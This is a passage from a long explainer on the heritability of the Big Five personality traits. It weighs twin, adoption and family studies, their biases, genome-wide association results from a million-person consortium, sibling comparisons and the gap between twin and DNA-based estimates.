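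Adoption separates genes from upbringing more directly. In the Texas Adoption Study, which Felson describes, children had gone to their adoptive families within days of birth. At 17, their personalities correlated with those of their biological mothers but not with those of their adoptive mothers. But agencies screen adoptive parents, so adoptive homes vary less than homes in general, which makes the effects of the home harder to detect. Agencies may also place children in families that resemble their biological ones, which can make those effects look genetic.

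In a newer study, *Familial Similarity and Heritability of Personality Traits and Life Satisfaction*, Mõttus, Kandler and colleagues suggest that ordinary relatives are more alike than the older figures imply. They argue that most family studies underestimate resemblance because they use a single method, usually self-ratings. A mother and son may be equally tidy, but if she has stricter standards she will give herself a lower score. The remedy is to compare ratings from different people. Suppose a mother's rating of herself correlates 0.10 with a friend's rating of her son, and people's self-ratings generally correlate 0.50 with their friends' ratings of them. The estimated true correlation between mother and son is then 0.10 ÷ 0.50, or 0.20.

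The researchers collected both kinds of rating for 522 parent-child pairs, 388 sibling pairs and 476 pairs of more distant relatives, such as grandparents and grandchildren. The correlation was about 0.20 for both parent-child and sibling pairs. They estimated heritability at about 40 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent in typical self-report studies.

The family estimate of 0.40 is close to the twin estimate of 0.47, but this doesn't show that the two methods agree, because the twin figure comes from self-ratings and would also rise if researchers corrected it in the same way. Mõttus told Medical Xpress (2024) that, on the most accurate estimates, about two-thirds of the reasons people differ in personality have something to do with their genes. If he is right, correction raises both estimates but doesn't close the gap between them. Estimates from measured DNA are generally lower than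 those from twins, though they leave out rare variants and non-additive effects.

Estimates from these designs differ less for the shared home environment than for genes. Mõttus and his colleagues also analysed self-ratings from 32,004 people and found that growing up together did not make relatives more alike. Parents may still affect their children, because c² counts only effects that make siblings similar. If a divorce makes one child anxious and the other independent, those effects count towards the remainder, even though both children went through it. The experiences that psychologists have measured explain far less of the variance than twin studies attribute to the environment, a gap that Bratko and colleagues call "missing environmentality".

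### Do identical twins have more similar surroundings?

The twin formulas rely on the equal environments assumption, which is that the environment makes identical twins no more alike than fraternal twins. If it is false, twin studies overstate heritability, because the formulas double any extra environmental likeness between identical twins. For example, if the shared environment accounts for 0.15 of the variance among identical twins but only 0.10 among fraternal twins, the heritability estimate will be too high by 0.10, twice the difference.

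Identical twins have more similar surroundings than fraternal twins. They are more likely to have worn the same clothes and shared friends, and they see each other more often as adults. In the most cited test of whether this affects personality, John Loehlin and Robert Nichols studied American high-school twins who had taken a scholarship exam in 1962. They asked parents how similarly they had treated their twins, and found that differences in treatment hardly correlated with differences in personality, interests or test scores.

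The psychologist Jay Joseph, who argued in *The equal environment assumption of the classical twin method* that the assumption fails, later objected that parents may not like to admit treating their children differently. Felson therefore reanalysed the data using the twins' own answers. The average correlation rose from about 0.04 to 0.06, or to 0.09 when he combined these answers into a single measure. Joseph was right that the choice of informant matters, but the effect is still small.

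Felson then ran a broader test on a national sample of American twins aged 25 to 74. He measured how similar their childhoods had been, how long they had lived together, how often they met, how close they felt and how much they relied on each other's advice. He estimated the heritability of 32 outcomes, including the Big Five, with and without controlling for these measures. The controls lowered heritability by an average of about 14 per cent, compared with 7 per cent in simulations where similar environments did not bias the estimates. Even the full 14 per cent drop would lower a heritability of 0.50 only to 0.43. The heritability of neuroticism fell further, from 0.40 to 0.28, but Felson could not reproduce that result in the survey's follow-up of the same twins about ten years later.

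These controls may remove too much. If identical twins spend more time together because they have similar temperaments, part of the apparent effect of their surroundings is really an effect of their genes. Conley, Rauscher and colleagues (2013), in *Heritability and the equal environments assumption*, avoided much of this problem by studying identical twins who grew up believing they were fraternal, often because a doctor had misclassified them at birth. If identical twins are alike because everyone treats them as identical, these pairs should be less alike than other identical twins. They were no less alike in height, weight, depression, attention problems or school grades. The results support the equal environments assumption, though none of these outcomes is a Big Five trait.

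Critics reply that researchers have measured the wrong things. Fosse and colleagues (2015), in *A Critical Assessment of the Equal-Environment Assumption of the Twin Method*, argue that the relevant experiences for schizophrenia are adversities such as ill-treatment, and that nobody had shown that twins who are dressed alike also have more similar experiences of adversity. The objection also applies to personality, but it is harder to act on there because psychologists don't know which experiences shape the Big Five. Felson's measures of closeness and advice partly address it. He concludes that the assumption is not strictly true but that the bias is modest, which fits the evidence better than either extreme.

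### Errors and habits in the ratings

Twin studies of personality analyse ratings, which contrast effects can distort. For example, a parent may call one fraternal twin "the shy one" because her sister is louder, although both are about average compared with other children. Suppose the true correlations are 0.45 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins, and contrast lowers the fraternal correlation to 0.20. The heritability estimate then rises from 0.40 to 0.50, and the shared-environment estimate falls from 0.05 to −0.05. Contrast can therefore produce an impossible negative estimate, as non-additive genes can.

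Self-ratings avoid the parent's bias, but fraternal twins may still define themselves against each other. They may exaggerate their differences when rating themselves, or they may actually become more different. In both cases the formula overstates heritability because it treats the extra difference as genetic, even though the ratings are accurate when the twins really have become more different.

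Parents can also make the opposite mistake and rate identical twins as more alike than they are. In one study of toddlers' activity levels, parents' ratings of identical twins correlated at 0.82, although the reliability of the scale was only 0.78. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that isn't random error, so a correlation above it suggests that having one parent rate both twins made their scores more alike. This bias inflates estimates of heritability if it affects identical twins more than fraternal twins, and estimates of the shared environment's influence if it affects both equally.

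Random error, by contrast, lowers both twin correlations and adds to the remainder, so studies that ignore it understate heritability and overstate the effect of experience. Dividing the correlations of 0.45 and 0.20 by a reliability of 0.78 gives about 0.58 and 0.26, which raises the heritability from 0.50 to 0.64. In *Genetic and Environmental Continuity in Personality Development*, Briley and Tucker-Drob (2014) made a similar correction in a meta-analysis of longitudinal studies of twins and other siblings, which reduced the environmental share from 52 to 31 per cent.

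That correction removes only the inconsistency between questionnaire items, not a person's lasting habits of self-description, such as modesty or a tendency to choose extreme answers. If these habits have nothing to do with genes, they add to the remainder and lower the heritability estimate, as Mõttus and his colleagues argue. But if genes affect how modestly people describe themselves, identical twins will share that modesty, and researchers using self-ratings will count it as part of the trait. One way to check for this is to have a different friend rate each twin, and an early German comparison found that such ratings gave much the same results as self-ratings.

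### When genes and surroundings are not separate

The simple model adds genetic and environmental influences as if they were independent, but people's genes affect the surroundings they end up in. *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics* reports an average heritability of about 25 per cent even for measures of parenting, social support and life events. A sociable child, for example, goes to more parties and attracts more invitations. If the parties then make the child more sociable still, a twin study counts the whole effect as genetic, because identical twins tend to go to similar numbers of parties. The estimate correctly includes differences that originate in genes but understates how much the parties contributed, so whether it is biased depends on the question.

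The same surroundings can affect people differently depending on their genes. Suppose a strict home makes children with one set of variants anxious and has no effect on others. Identical twins in that home will react alike, and fraternal twins often won't, so the twin formula counts the interaction as heritability. If genes interact with something only one twin experiences, such as bullying by a classmate, even identical twins will differ, and the interaction adds to the remainder.

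The formulas also assume that people choose partners at random. If extraverts tend to marry extraverts, fraternal twins will share more than half of the variants that matter for extraversion. This raises the correlation between fraternal twins more than that between identical twins, so a twin study understates heritability and overstates the effect of the shared environment. Non-random partner choice therefore can't explain the negative estimate for the shared environment.

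These biases don't cancel out in any predictable way. Unequal environments and contrast effects push twin estimates up, while measurement error pushes them down, and the size of each bias varies with the questionnaire and the sample. Studies of twins, adopted children and ordinary relatives all show that genetic differences contribute to personality differences, so that conclusion is secure, but the exact percentage of variation due to genes is much less certain.

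### Heritability changes with age

In Briley and Tucker-Drob's meta-analysis of 24 studies and 21,057 pairs of siblings, the heritability of personality averaged 48 per cent. It was nearly 70 per cent close to birth, fell by a little over one percentage point a year until the age of 15, and declined very slowly after that. The heritability of intelligence, by contrast, rises from about 40 per cent in childhood to more than 60 per cent in adulthood.

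Heritability can fall without genes mattering less. If genetic variance stays at 50 while environmental variance grows from 25 to 50, heritability drops from 67 to 50 per cent. Something like this may happen in childhood. *Kids becoming less alike* (Mõttus et al., 2019) describes an earlier study in which parents' ratings of their children became more varied from early childhood until early adolescence on every broad trait except extraversion.

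Changes in genetic variance across adulthood differ between traits. In *How genetic and environmental variance in personality traits shift*, Kandler, Bratko and colleagues (2021) combined data on 7,026 twins aged 14 to 90 from four countries. Genetic variance in extraversion, agreeableness and openness rose with age and then fell, while in conscientiousness it declined throughout. For most traits, experience accounted for a growing share of the differences between people.

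Briley and Tucker-Drob also tested Five-Factor Theory's account of stability. People's rank order on a trait becomes steadier as they grow up. If biological maturation explains this, the main reason should be that genetic influences become steadier. To test this, researchers correlate one twin's score at one age with the other twin's score several years later. If the correlation is higher for identical twins than for fraternal twins, genes are contributing to stability.

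Genes contributed moderately to the stability of personality, and their contribution changed little with age. The environmental contribution rose from almost nothing in early childhood to nearly the level of the genetic one. In the curves that Briley and Tucker-Drob fitted, the correlation between scores taken about five and a half years apart eventually reaches about 0.71, of which roughly 0.38 comes from genetic influences and 0.33 from environmental ones. So most of the increase in stability over a lifetime came from environmental influences.

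This is a problem for McCrae and Costa, who treated the stability of adult traits as evidence that experience doesn't shape them. They could repeat their objection to self-ratings, which most of these studies used, or point to lasting physical influences, such as illness, which twin studies count as environmental. Neither reply restores their argument, because stability is no longer a reason to think that genes alone maintain traits.

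### What a heritability of 40 per cent does not mean

Heritability describes differences among people in a population. A heritability of 40 per cent does not mean that 40 per cent of Anna's extraversion comes from her genes and 60 per cent from her life, because she needed both genes and an environment to develop the trait at all. Nor does it mean that we can accurately predict a child's personality from a parent's. If parents' and children's scores have a correlation of 0.20, a parent's score accounts for 4 per cent of the variance in children's scores, and the children of very extraverted parents vary almost as much as other children.

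A high heritability doesn't limit how much a trait can change. Defenders of Five-Factor Theory often compare personality traits to height, whose heritability can be as high as 90 per cent in well-fed populations. Yet better nutrition has made whole populations taller, and it can do so without changing who is taller than whom. *Genetics and Learning*, a review of research on educational attainment, makes the general point that heritability doesn't measure how sensitive a trait is to a change in the environment. A new kind of schooling or therapy could change a highly heritable trait, and researchers couldn't predict this from the trait's heritability among people who had never had it.

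A heritability estimate is also specific to the population studied. Most twins in this literature come from Western Europe, North America and Australia. Bratko and colleagues suggest that heritability might be lower in more collectivist societies, but there are too few studies to test this.

Finally, heritability doesn't show how genes affect behaviour. Felson gives the example of depression, which had a heritability of about 0.40 in his sample. Genes might affect the chemistry of mood. Or children might become depressed when their temperament clashes with the way their parents bring them up, in which case the genetic effect found in a twin study could depend just as much on the parents. Similarly, a twin study would give the same heritability for extraversion whether genes acted by changing how rewarding company feels or by changing looks, which could matter if people are friendlier to attractive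 children.

Heritability also does not separate basic tendencies from characteristic adaptations. Felson chose his 32 outcomes because earlier studies had found genetic influence on them. They include churchgoing, racial prejudice and self-employment, which McCrae and Costa would class as habits, attitudes and roles. The average heritability across the nearly 18,000 human characteristics that twin researchers have studied is 0.49, almost the same as for personality.

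## What DNA studies have found about the Big Five

Since the 1990s, researchers have been able to measure people's DNA and test whether those with a particular variant score higher or lower on a trait. They have linked more than a thousand variants to the Big Five. But common variants together account for only about 5 to 13 per cent of the differences between people, depending on the trait and on how researchers allow for errors in the questionnaires. Twin studies, which infer genetic effects from how alike relatives are rather than from their DNA, attribute nearly half of the differences to genes.

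Most of this work concerns single nucleotide polymorphisms, or SNPs. DNA is a sequence of about three billion chemical letters (A, C, G and T), and a SNP is a place in the sequence where the letter commonly differs between people. Everyone inherits one copy of the sequence from each parent, so a person can have zero, one or two copies of a given letter at a SNP.

### The search for single genes

At first researchers could afford to measure only a few variants, so they picked "candidate" genes whose known function suggested a link to personality. *Personality Genomics* (Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the serotonin transporter gene, 5-HTT, which regulates a brain chemical that antianxiety drugs act on. Researchers also linked DRD4, a gene for a dopamine receptor, to novelty seeking, which Cloninger had tied to dopamine.

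Nearly all of these findings failed to replicate, and large meta-analyses later confirmed that most were false positives. The samples were small, and researchers often tested several variants without correcting for the number of tests. In *Personality Is Linked to Genes, New Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026), the psychologist Denis Bratko said that decades of studies had failed because researchers were looking for one or a few genes with a huge effect.

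The variants since linked to extraversion typically shift it by about 0.009 of a standard deviation per copy. If two versions of such a variant are equally common, testing it in 500 people will give a significant result at the usual 5 per cent level about 5.2 per cent of the time. A variant with no effect will give one 5 per cent of the time, so a significant result in a sample of that size is almost no evidence that the variant affects extraversion.

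### How a genome-wide association study works

In a genome-wide association study (GWAS), researchers don't have to guess which genes matter. They test millions of SNPs one at a time, each with the same equation:

trait score = constant + β × number of copies + controls + remainder

The controls usually include age, sex and measures of ancestry. The coefficient β is the difference in the trait associated with each extra copy of one version.

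With a million independent tests at the 5 per cent level, about 50,000 SNPs would appear significant by chance. Researchers therefore divide 0.05 by a million and accept a SNP only if its p-value is below 0.00000005. Even then, they can't tell whether that SNP or a nearby variant is responsible, because people inherit neighbouring variants together in blocks. They report the SNP with the strongest association in each region, or locus, as the "lead" variant.

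This strict threshold and the tiny effects are why a GWAS needs so many people. If a fraction p of the copies in the population are of one version, the SNP accounts for this share of the variance in a standardised trait:

share of variance = 2 × p × (1 − p) × β²

For p = 0.5 and β = 0.009, the share is about 0.004 per cent. Researchers need roughly 730,000 people for an even chance of detecting a variant like this. With 17,375 people, the size of one of the first studies of the Big Five, the chance is about two in a million.

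The findings so far are consistent with the need for large samples. A 2010 study of 4,000 Italians found no genetic variants significantly associated with any of the five traits, and a later study of extraversion in 63,030 people also found none. For neuroticism, researchers could use the UK Biobank, a health study in which about half a million people had answered 12 questions about the trait. By 2018 they had found 136 loci associated with neuroticism in a combined sample of 449,484 people.

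Gupta, Galimberti, Liu and their colleagues (2024) added data from about 224,000 American veterans to the earlier data in *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits*. They found 208 loci for neuroticism but no more than 14 for any other trait. The sample for neuroticism was more than twice as large, so the higher count doesn't mean that neuroticism is more genetic than the other traits.

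### Adding up small effects

Researchers use all the SNPs at once to estimate SNP heritability, the share of trait differences that common variants together account for. Counting only the significant SNPs would underestimate the total genetic contribution, because most variants that affect a trait have effects too small to pass the significance threshold.

A widely used method, LD score regression, relies on the blocks of neighbouring variants. A SNP that correlates with many neighbours has more chances to pick up the effect of a variant that matters. If thousands of variants affect the trait, SNPs with many correlated neighbours should therefore show stronger associations on average. A SNP's LD score measures how much it correlates with its neighbours, and χ² measures the strength of its association with the trait. Without confounding:

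average χ² = 1 + (N × h² × LD score) ÷ M

Here N is the number of people, h² is the SNP heritability and M is the number of SNPs. If N is 600,000, M is 6 million and h² is 0.09, SNPs with an LD score of 20 should have an average χ² of 1.18, and SNPs with a score of 200 should average 2.8. Researchers estimate h² from the observed slope. They can also check whether differences in ancestry produced the associations. If they had, χ² would be higher for all SNPs, whatever their LD scores, so the line would start above 1 instead of being steeper.

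Researchers can also use the estimates to calculate a person's polygenic score by multiplying each variant's β by the number of copies the person carries and adding up the results. Suppose three variants have effects of 0.010, −0.006 and 0.008 on extraversion, and Anna carries two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third. Her score is 0.020 − 0.006 + 0, or 0.014. Real scores often include millions of variants. Researchers have to test these scores on people who were not in the original GWAS, because the estimates partly reflect chance patterns in that sample.

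### A million people

For the largest study of this kind, the Revived Genomics of Personality Consortium pooled 46 cohorts, or groups of participants. In May 2025, Schwaba, Clapp Sullivan and colleagues posted a preprint (a version released before journal publication), *Robust inference and widespread genetic correlates from a large-scale genetic association study*, which reported 1,257 lead variants. *Nature* published the final version, *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality*, in September 2026, with 1,260 lead variants, 824 of them new. The table compares the preprint's results for each trait with those of Gupta and colleagues.

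| Trait | People (Gupta) | Loci (Gupta) | People (preprint) | Lead variants (preprint) | SNP heritability (preprint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 298,772 | 14 | 662,617 | 258 | 9.3% |
| Agreeableness | 252,749 | 3 | 611,037 | 39 | 4.8% |
| Conscientiousness | 252,253 | 2 | 641,167 | 131 | 7.1% |
| Neuroticism | 682,688 | 208 | 1,136,711 | 703 | 8.3% |
| Openness | 237,390 | 7 | 611,985 | 126 | 7.4% |

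The samples for the four traits other than neuroticism grew two- to threefold, but the number of variants found for each rose at least 13-fold. We would expect this if the earlier samples had been slightly too small to detect many of the variants. SNP heritability, which Gupta and colleagues had estimated at 4.1 to 7.8 per cent, changed much less because it doesn't depend on how many SNPs pass the significance threshold.

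Each variant has a tiny effect. According to the preprint, one copy of a typical lead variant for extraversion would move a person from the 50th percentile to the 50.35th. By the preprint's estimate, the genetic influence on each trait is spread over the equivalent of about 16,000 independent SNPs. On this measure, the genetic influences on four of the five traits are spread at least as widely as those on 31 of the 32 other characteristics in an earlier comparison, which included schizophrenia and smoking.

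Of the regions the consortium identified, 82 per cent were associated with only one of the five traits. The researchers also calculated genetic correlations, which measure how closely variants' effects on one trait match their effects on another. A genetic correlation is 1 if the effects match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The average between pairs of Big Five traits, ignoring sign, was 0.19, about the same as the correlation between people's questionnaire scores.

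News reports have given several figures for SNP heritability, and these measure slightly different things. The range of 4.8 to 9.3 per cent comes from the pooled data and includes only genetic effects that are consistent across cohorts. Nature Asia's *Genetic variants associated with human personality* (2026) gives 7.4 to 10.6 per cent. This matches the preprint's average of separate estimates for each cohort, which also includes effects found only in some cohorts. Greenwood's "up to around 13%" fits the published abstract's range of 9.3 to 13.3 per cent for questionnaires of typical reliability. The preprint gave a higher estimate, 10.5 to 16.2 per cent, for a hypothetical questionnaire without error.

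The remaining differences include the effects of rare variants, combinations of variants and measurement error in the questionnaires, as well as the environment. These figures therefore don't support the statement in idw's *What's in our genes* (2026) that "the rest depends on the environment: on upbringing, social circles and life experiences".

Polygenic scores predict even less than SNP heritability would allow, because researchers have only rough estimates of each variant's effect. In five cohorts outside the main analysis, the scores explained on average from 1.0 per cent of the differences in agreeableness to 3.6 per cent of those in extraversion, according to the preprint. Someone whose polygenic score for extraversion is one standard deviation above average should be about 0.19 of a standard deviation more extraverted than average, but people with that score would still vary in extraversion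 almost as much as everyone else. Michel Nivard, one of the senior researchers, told ScienceAlert that if we want to know an individual's personality we can simply measure it, and that "genes wouldn't add anything there".

The scores work less well for people with African-like genomes, who made up at most about 7 per cent of the sample for any trait. In the preprint, the extraversion score predicted extraversion in both American cohorts tested, and the neuroticism score predicted neuroticism in one. The other three scores did not significantly predict their traits. Ancestry affects which variants are common and which are inherited together, so a SNP that marks an important variant in one population may not do so in another.

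The biological findings are still broad. For every trait except agreeableness, the associations were concentrated in genes that are active in the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain involved in planning and self-control. The signal was weak for dopamine and serotonin neurons, which figure in several theories of the Big Five. Associations were also strong in genes that rarely carry severely damaging mutations, presumably because people with such mutations tend to have fewer children. Schwaba and colleagues conclude that natural selection has removed variants with large effects on personality. This conclusion fits poorly with theories that selection keeps both agreeable and antagonistic people in the population, although both processes could be at work.

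### Comparing brothers and sisters

A variant can correlate with a trait without affecting it. Suppose a variant is more common in the north of a country, where people also grow up in a more reserved culture. A GWAS could then link the variant to introversion even if it had no effect on personality. Similarly, if nervous parents create tense homes and also pass on variants associated with nervousness, some of the home's effect will look like an effect of the variants. And if extraverts tend to marry extraverts, variants that increase extraversion will correlate with each other, so each will seem to have a larger effect than it does.

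Comparing siblings removes most of these problems. Full siblings have the same ancestry and usually the same home, but chance determines which of a parent's two copies of each gene a child inherits, so comparing siblings resembles an experiment in which researchers assign variants at random. If the sibling with more "extraverted" variants also tends to be more extraverted, the family's background can't be the reason.

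The consortium first tested polygenic scores on fraternal twins in 2,956 Dutch and 4,751 British families. Differences between the twins' scores predicted differences in their personalities about as strongly as the scores predicted personality among unrelated people, with an average effect 100.9 per cent as large. In earlier research on educational attainment, the figure was about 60 per cent, which suggests that family background and ancestry account for much of the usual association between DNA and schooling.

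The researchers then used Icelandic data on 34,506 people and their parents. A parent passes on only one of the two copies at each place in the genome, so the other copy can affect the child only through the environment the parent provides. If the variants that parents did not pass on still predicted the child's personality, this would be evidence that parents' genes influence the child through the home. These variants explained very little; in the preprint, the variants that children inherited accounted for about 96 per cent of the prediction on average, compared with 75 per cent for education. The variants that parents did not pass on made a significant difference only for conscientiousness.

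Nivard said in Live Science's *1 million people's genes reveal the heritability of the Big Five personality* that the team had "basically" ruled out any simple social process by which parents directly influence personality. This goes too far, because the Icelandic test detects only parental influences that correlate with the parents' own variants for the trait in question. It would miss influences that have little to do with those variants, such as the effects of moving house or getting divorced.

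The most stringent test was a separate GWAS within families, with 31,544 to 50,725 people per trait. Its estimates had an average genetic correlation of 0.86 with those from the general population. The correlation would have been much lower if family background had produced most of the associations in the population, because those associations would have disappeared or followed a different pattern among siblings.

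However, the correlation varied by trait. In the preprint it was 1.00 for extraversion and 0.94 for openness, but 0.75 for neuroticism and 0.79 for agreeableness, and the last two were significantly below 1. These figures are imprecise because the within-family sample was small for a GWAS, but some of the associations with neuroticism and agreeableness may reflect family background.

A genetic correlation also compares only the pattern of effects, so it could be high even if every effect were half as large among siblings. The researchers therefore compared SNP heritability in the same cohorts with and without the family controls. With the controls, it was significantly lower only for openness, falling from 19.4 to 13.4 per cent. They traced this drop to an unusually high estimate without the controls in one Estonian cohort. Earlier studies had found that SNP heritability fell by at least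 half for education, depression and household income.

Partner choice was not a serious problem either. The consortium used DNA from more than 300,000 pairs of spouses, siblings and cousins to estimate the genetic correlation between parents, which was between 0.01 and 0.04 for the Big Five. The estimate for education is 0.37.

These results are good evidence that inherited variants affect personality, though there is no single personality gene (Schwaba, cited in DeJong, 2026). They don't show how the variants have their effect. In the UK Biobank, people with higher polygenic scores for openness were more likely to have moved to cosmopolitan neighbourhoods by later adulthood. *New study finds the DNA of personality is linked to life outcomes* (DeJong, 2026) suggests that living in such places may in turn make people more open. If it does, a comparison of siblings would count the neighbourhood's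 influence as part of the genetic effect, just as a twin study would. McCrae and Costa's theory doesn't allow a neighbourhood to change a trait, but DNA associations alone can't rule out such a change.

The consortium also used a method called Mendelian randomisation to look for effects of experience on personality. If schooling changes personality, genetic variants that lead people to stay in school longer should also be associated with differences in personality. In the preprint, the researchers found nine plausible effects of this kind, with education, higher body weight and starting to smoke each affecting personality. An effect of smoking or weight is compatible with Five-Factor Theory, since both can act on the body, but an effect of education would contradict it.

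The evidence about education is suggestive at best. The method works only if the variants affect personality solely through schooling, and according to *Personality Genomics*, personality traits often violate the method's assumptions. The variants linked to education are also much more confounded with family background than those linked to personality.

### Ratings by people who know them

Most participants in these studies rated themselves. A variant linked to neuroticism might therefore affect how readily people admit to worrying rather than how much they worry. The consortium tested this in the Estonian Biobank, where 73,983 participants had rated themselves and 20,269 had been rated by people close to them. The researchers ran a separate GWAS on each set of ratings. The genetic correlation between the two sets averaged 0.84, so largely the same variants predict how people see themselves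 and how others see them.

This agreement makes it unlikely that the associations mainly reflect a style of answering questionnaires. It is weaker evidence that they reflect something inside the person, because friends and relatives partly rely on what people tell them about themselves. The agreement also varied by trait. In the preprint, the genetic correlation was 0.95 for agreeableness and 0.92 for extraversion, but 0.77 for neuroticism and 0.68 for conscientiousness. The lower correlation for neuroticism than for extraversion makes sense, since worry is harder to see than talkativeness. The result for conscientiousness is more surprising, because acquaintances can easily observe lateness and untidiness.

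The variants' effects were also similar across four groups of Western countries (average genetic correlation 0.86), four questionnaires (0.89) and three age groups (0.80). Agreeableness was the main exception, with correlations of only 0.65 across countries and 0.68 across questionnaires. This partly explains its low SNP heritability, because pooling the cohorts dilutes effects that differ between them. The questionnaires may emphasise different aspects of agreeableness, or cultures may differ in what they consider agreeable. *Personality Genomics* gives a deliberately contrived example in which the same variants make people sarcastic in Britain and America, but Americans consider sarcasm more disagreeable.

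### The gap between DNA and twin estimates

Geneticists call the gap between twin and DNA estimates "missing heritability". It exists for most human characteristics but is unusually large for personality. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* gives typical figures of 50 to 60 per cent from twin studies and 20 to 30 per cent from GWAS. For the Big Five, twin studies give about 47 per cent, and GWAS give about 9 to 13 per cent with questionnaires of typical reliability.

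Poor questionnaires partly explain why SNP heritability estimates are lower than twin estimates. Large biobanks often use only a few questions per trait, and the consortium found higher SNP heritability in cohorts whose questionnaires were more internally consistent. But twin studies use imperfect questionnaires too, so correcting for measurement error raises both estimates. The published SNP range of 9.3 to 13.3 per cent already allows for the shortest and least reliable questionnaires, and is still far below the twin estimates.

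Another reason for the gap is that a GWAS measures only additive effects, as Juan Ordoñana, a psychobiologist not involved in the research, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *Genetic variants linked to human personality have been identified*. The twin model with non-additive effects puts the additive part of heritability at about 33 per cent, which would account for about 14 percentage points of the gap. If contrast effects between fraternal twins distort the twin correlations, some of those 14 points are not genetic.

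The additive twin estimate is therefore about 20 points higher than the DNA estimate. Rare variants could account for much of this gap, since relatives share them but the SNPs in a GWAS mostly don't capture them. Hill, Arslan and colleagues (2018) reported signs of such additional effects on personality in *Genomic analysis of family data reveals additional genetic effects on intelligence*.

Height is an encouraging precedent. According to *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals*, common variants account for about 40 per cent of the differences in height, half of the roughly 80 per cent estimated by other methods. The estimate rises to about 70 per cent when researchers read people's entire genomes, including the rare variants. For body mass index, however, *On the modelling of variance components in classical twin studies* reports a whole-genome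 estimate of only about 30 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent from twins. Rare variants can therefore close most of the gap for one characteristic and leave a large one for another, and researchers have hardly begun to study them in personality.

The remaining possibility is that twin studies overstate heritability. Nivard told Live Science that twins tend to rate their personalities as similar for reasons unrelated to genetics, which inflates the estimates if identical twins do it more. This can't be the whole explanation, because doubling the correlation between parents and children, which doesn't depend on twins, gives an estimate of about 27 per cent, still at least twice the DNA estimate. Much of this difference probably comes from variants that a GWAS doesn't measure, unless parents make their children like themselves through upbringing, which adoption studies give little reason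 to believe.

Differences between populations explain only a little. A variant might increase extraversion in one country and not in another, and an analysis that pools the two would understate its effect. But when the consortium estimated heritability separately in each cohort, the average across the five traits rose only from 7.4 to 8.6 per cent.

Rare variants and non-additive effects probably explain most of the gap between the twin and DNA-based estimates, and inflated twin estimates probably explain some of it, but nobody yet knows how much each contributes. Researchers could settle much of this by sequencing the whole genomes of many people who had also completed a long personality questionnaire. If the DNA-based estimate for extraversion rose to about 30 per cent, as the additive twin model predicts, rare variants would be the main explanation. If it stayed near 15 per cent, we would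 have to lower the twin estimates or attribute much more of the genetic influence to combinations of variants.

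## Whether heritability shows that a trait is a single cause

Twin and DNA studies both show that genetic differences contribute to differences in extraversion. McCrae and Costa go further and treat extraversion as a single inner tendency that makes people talkative, cheerful and fond of parties. Heritability is weak evidence for this further claim, because a score can be heritable without measuring any one thing. Suppose we put height and neuroticism on a common scale and add them up for each person. If height has a heritability of 0.90, neuroticism has one of 0.47, and the two are unrelated, the total has a heritability of just under 0.70. A big enough GWAS would link hundreds of variants to the total, even though it isn't a property that makes people both tall and nervous.

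The Big Five differ from this total because the parts of each trait are correlated. Talkative people, for example, tend to be cheerful, though a single inner cause is only one possible reason for that.

### Why divorce is heritable

The behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer (2016) argues in *Weak Genetic Explanation 20 Years Later* that heritability is too common to tell us much about any particular trait. In 1991 he and Irving Gottesman had proposed, as the first law of behaviour genetics, that all psychological traits are heritable. Even divorce is heritable. A twin study described by Spain and Harms (2014) in *A sociogenomic perspective on neuroscience in organizational behavior* found that holding a job as a manager or supervisor is too, with a genetic share of 30 per cent. Divorce can be heritable without anyone being born with an inner tendency to divorce, because people differ from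 birth in ways that affect their tempers, health and looks, and any of these might affect whether a marriage lasts.

Turkheimer calls this weak genetic explanation, meaning only that genetic differences are correlated with differences in behaviour, by whatever route. A strong genetic explanation identifies a specific genetic mechanism behind the behaviour. His example is Huntington's disease, which causes both dementia and involuntary movements. It is hard to see why these symptoms occur together without knowing that a mutation in a single gene produces both.

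A strong explanation could involve many genes. If researchers found a network of genes with known effects on the brain that eventually compelled people to leave their spouses, Turkheimer would accept it as a strong explanation of divorce. We would then have to think of divorce as more like a disease or a compulsion.

He distrusts the phrase "genetic influence" because it blurs this difference. If cities with similar populations have similar crime rates, we could say that crime shows "demographic influence" without yet knowing what causes crime. Nor does a low heritability show that genes are unimportant. Having two arms has a heritability of zero, although genes direct the growth of arms.

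Turkheimer accepts that genes influence behaviour, but thinks it is an open question whether extraversion is more like Huntington's disease or more like divorce. He expected DNA studies to find many associations with behaviour, but thought they would be tiny, depend heavily on context and not add up to a theory of how the behaviour develops. He was right about their size for the Big Five. He seems to have overestimated how much they depend on context, at least in the West, where Schwaba and colleagues found that the variants had similar effects across countries and questionnaires. But researchers are still a long way from using those variants to explain how someone becomes an extravert.

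### The phenotypic null hypothesis

A null hypothesis is the assumption that researchers start from and try to reject. In behaviour genetics it had usually been that genes have no effect on a trait, but since that is nearly always false, rejecting it teaches us little. In 2014 Turkheimer, Pettersson and Horn proposed starting instead from the assumption that genetic variance has no structure of its own and follows the structure of the phenotype, which is the organism's observable characteristics. They called this the phenotypic null hypothesis.

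Turkheimer illustrates this with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. Psychiatrists have long known that the two conditions overlap but can be told apart. Geneticists then found that the same is true of the genetic influences on them, but this doesn't explain why the conditions are related in this way. By contrast, the gene for Huntington's disease explains a pattern of symptoms that would otherwise be puzzling.

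To test the hypothesis for personality, researchers separate the genetic part of each correlation between facets from the environmental part. They compare one twin's score on one facet with the other twin's score on another. If one twin's talkativeness predicts the other's cheerfulness better in identical twins than in fraternal twins, some of the same genetic differences affect both facets. Repeating this for every pair of facets gives one table of genetic correlations and another of environmental correlations, and researchers can run a factor analysis on each.

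Briley and Tucker-Drob summarise the results in *Broad Bandwidth or High Fidelity?* (2012). In 2001, McCrae and colleagues found five genetic factors that only roughly resembled the Big Five. Yamagata and colleagues pointed out that this team had estimated the genetic correlations by simple subtraction, which may have added noise. In 2006 they used a more precise method and found that the genetic and environmental factors both closely resembled the ordinary Big Five. Another group reported similar results that year.

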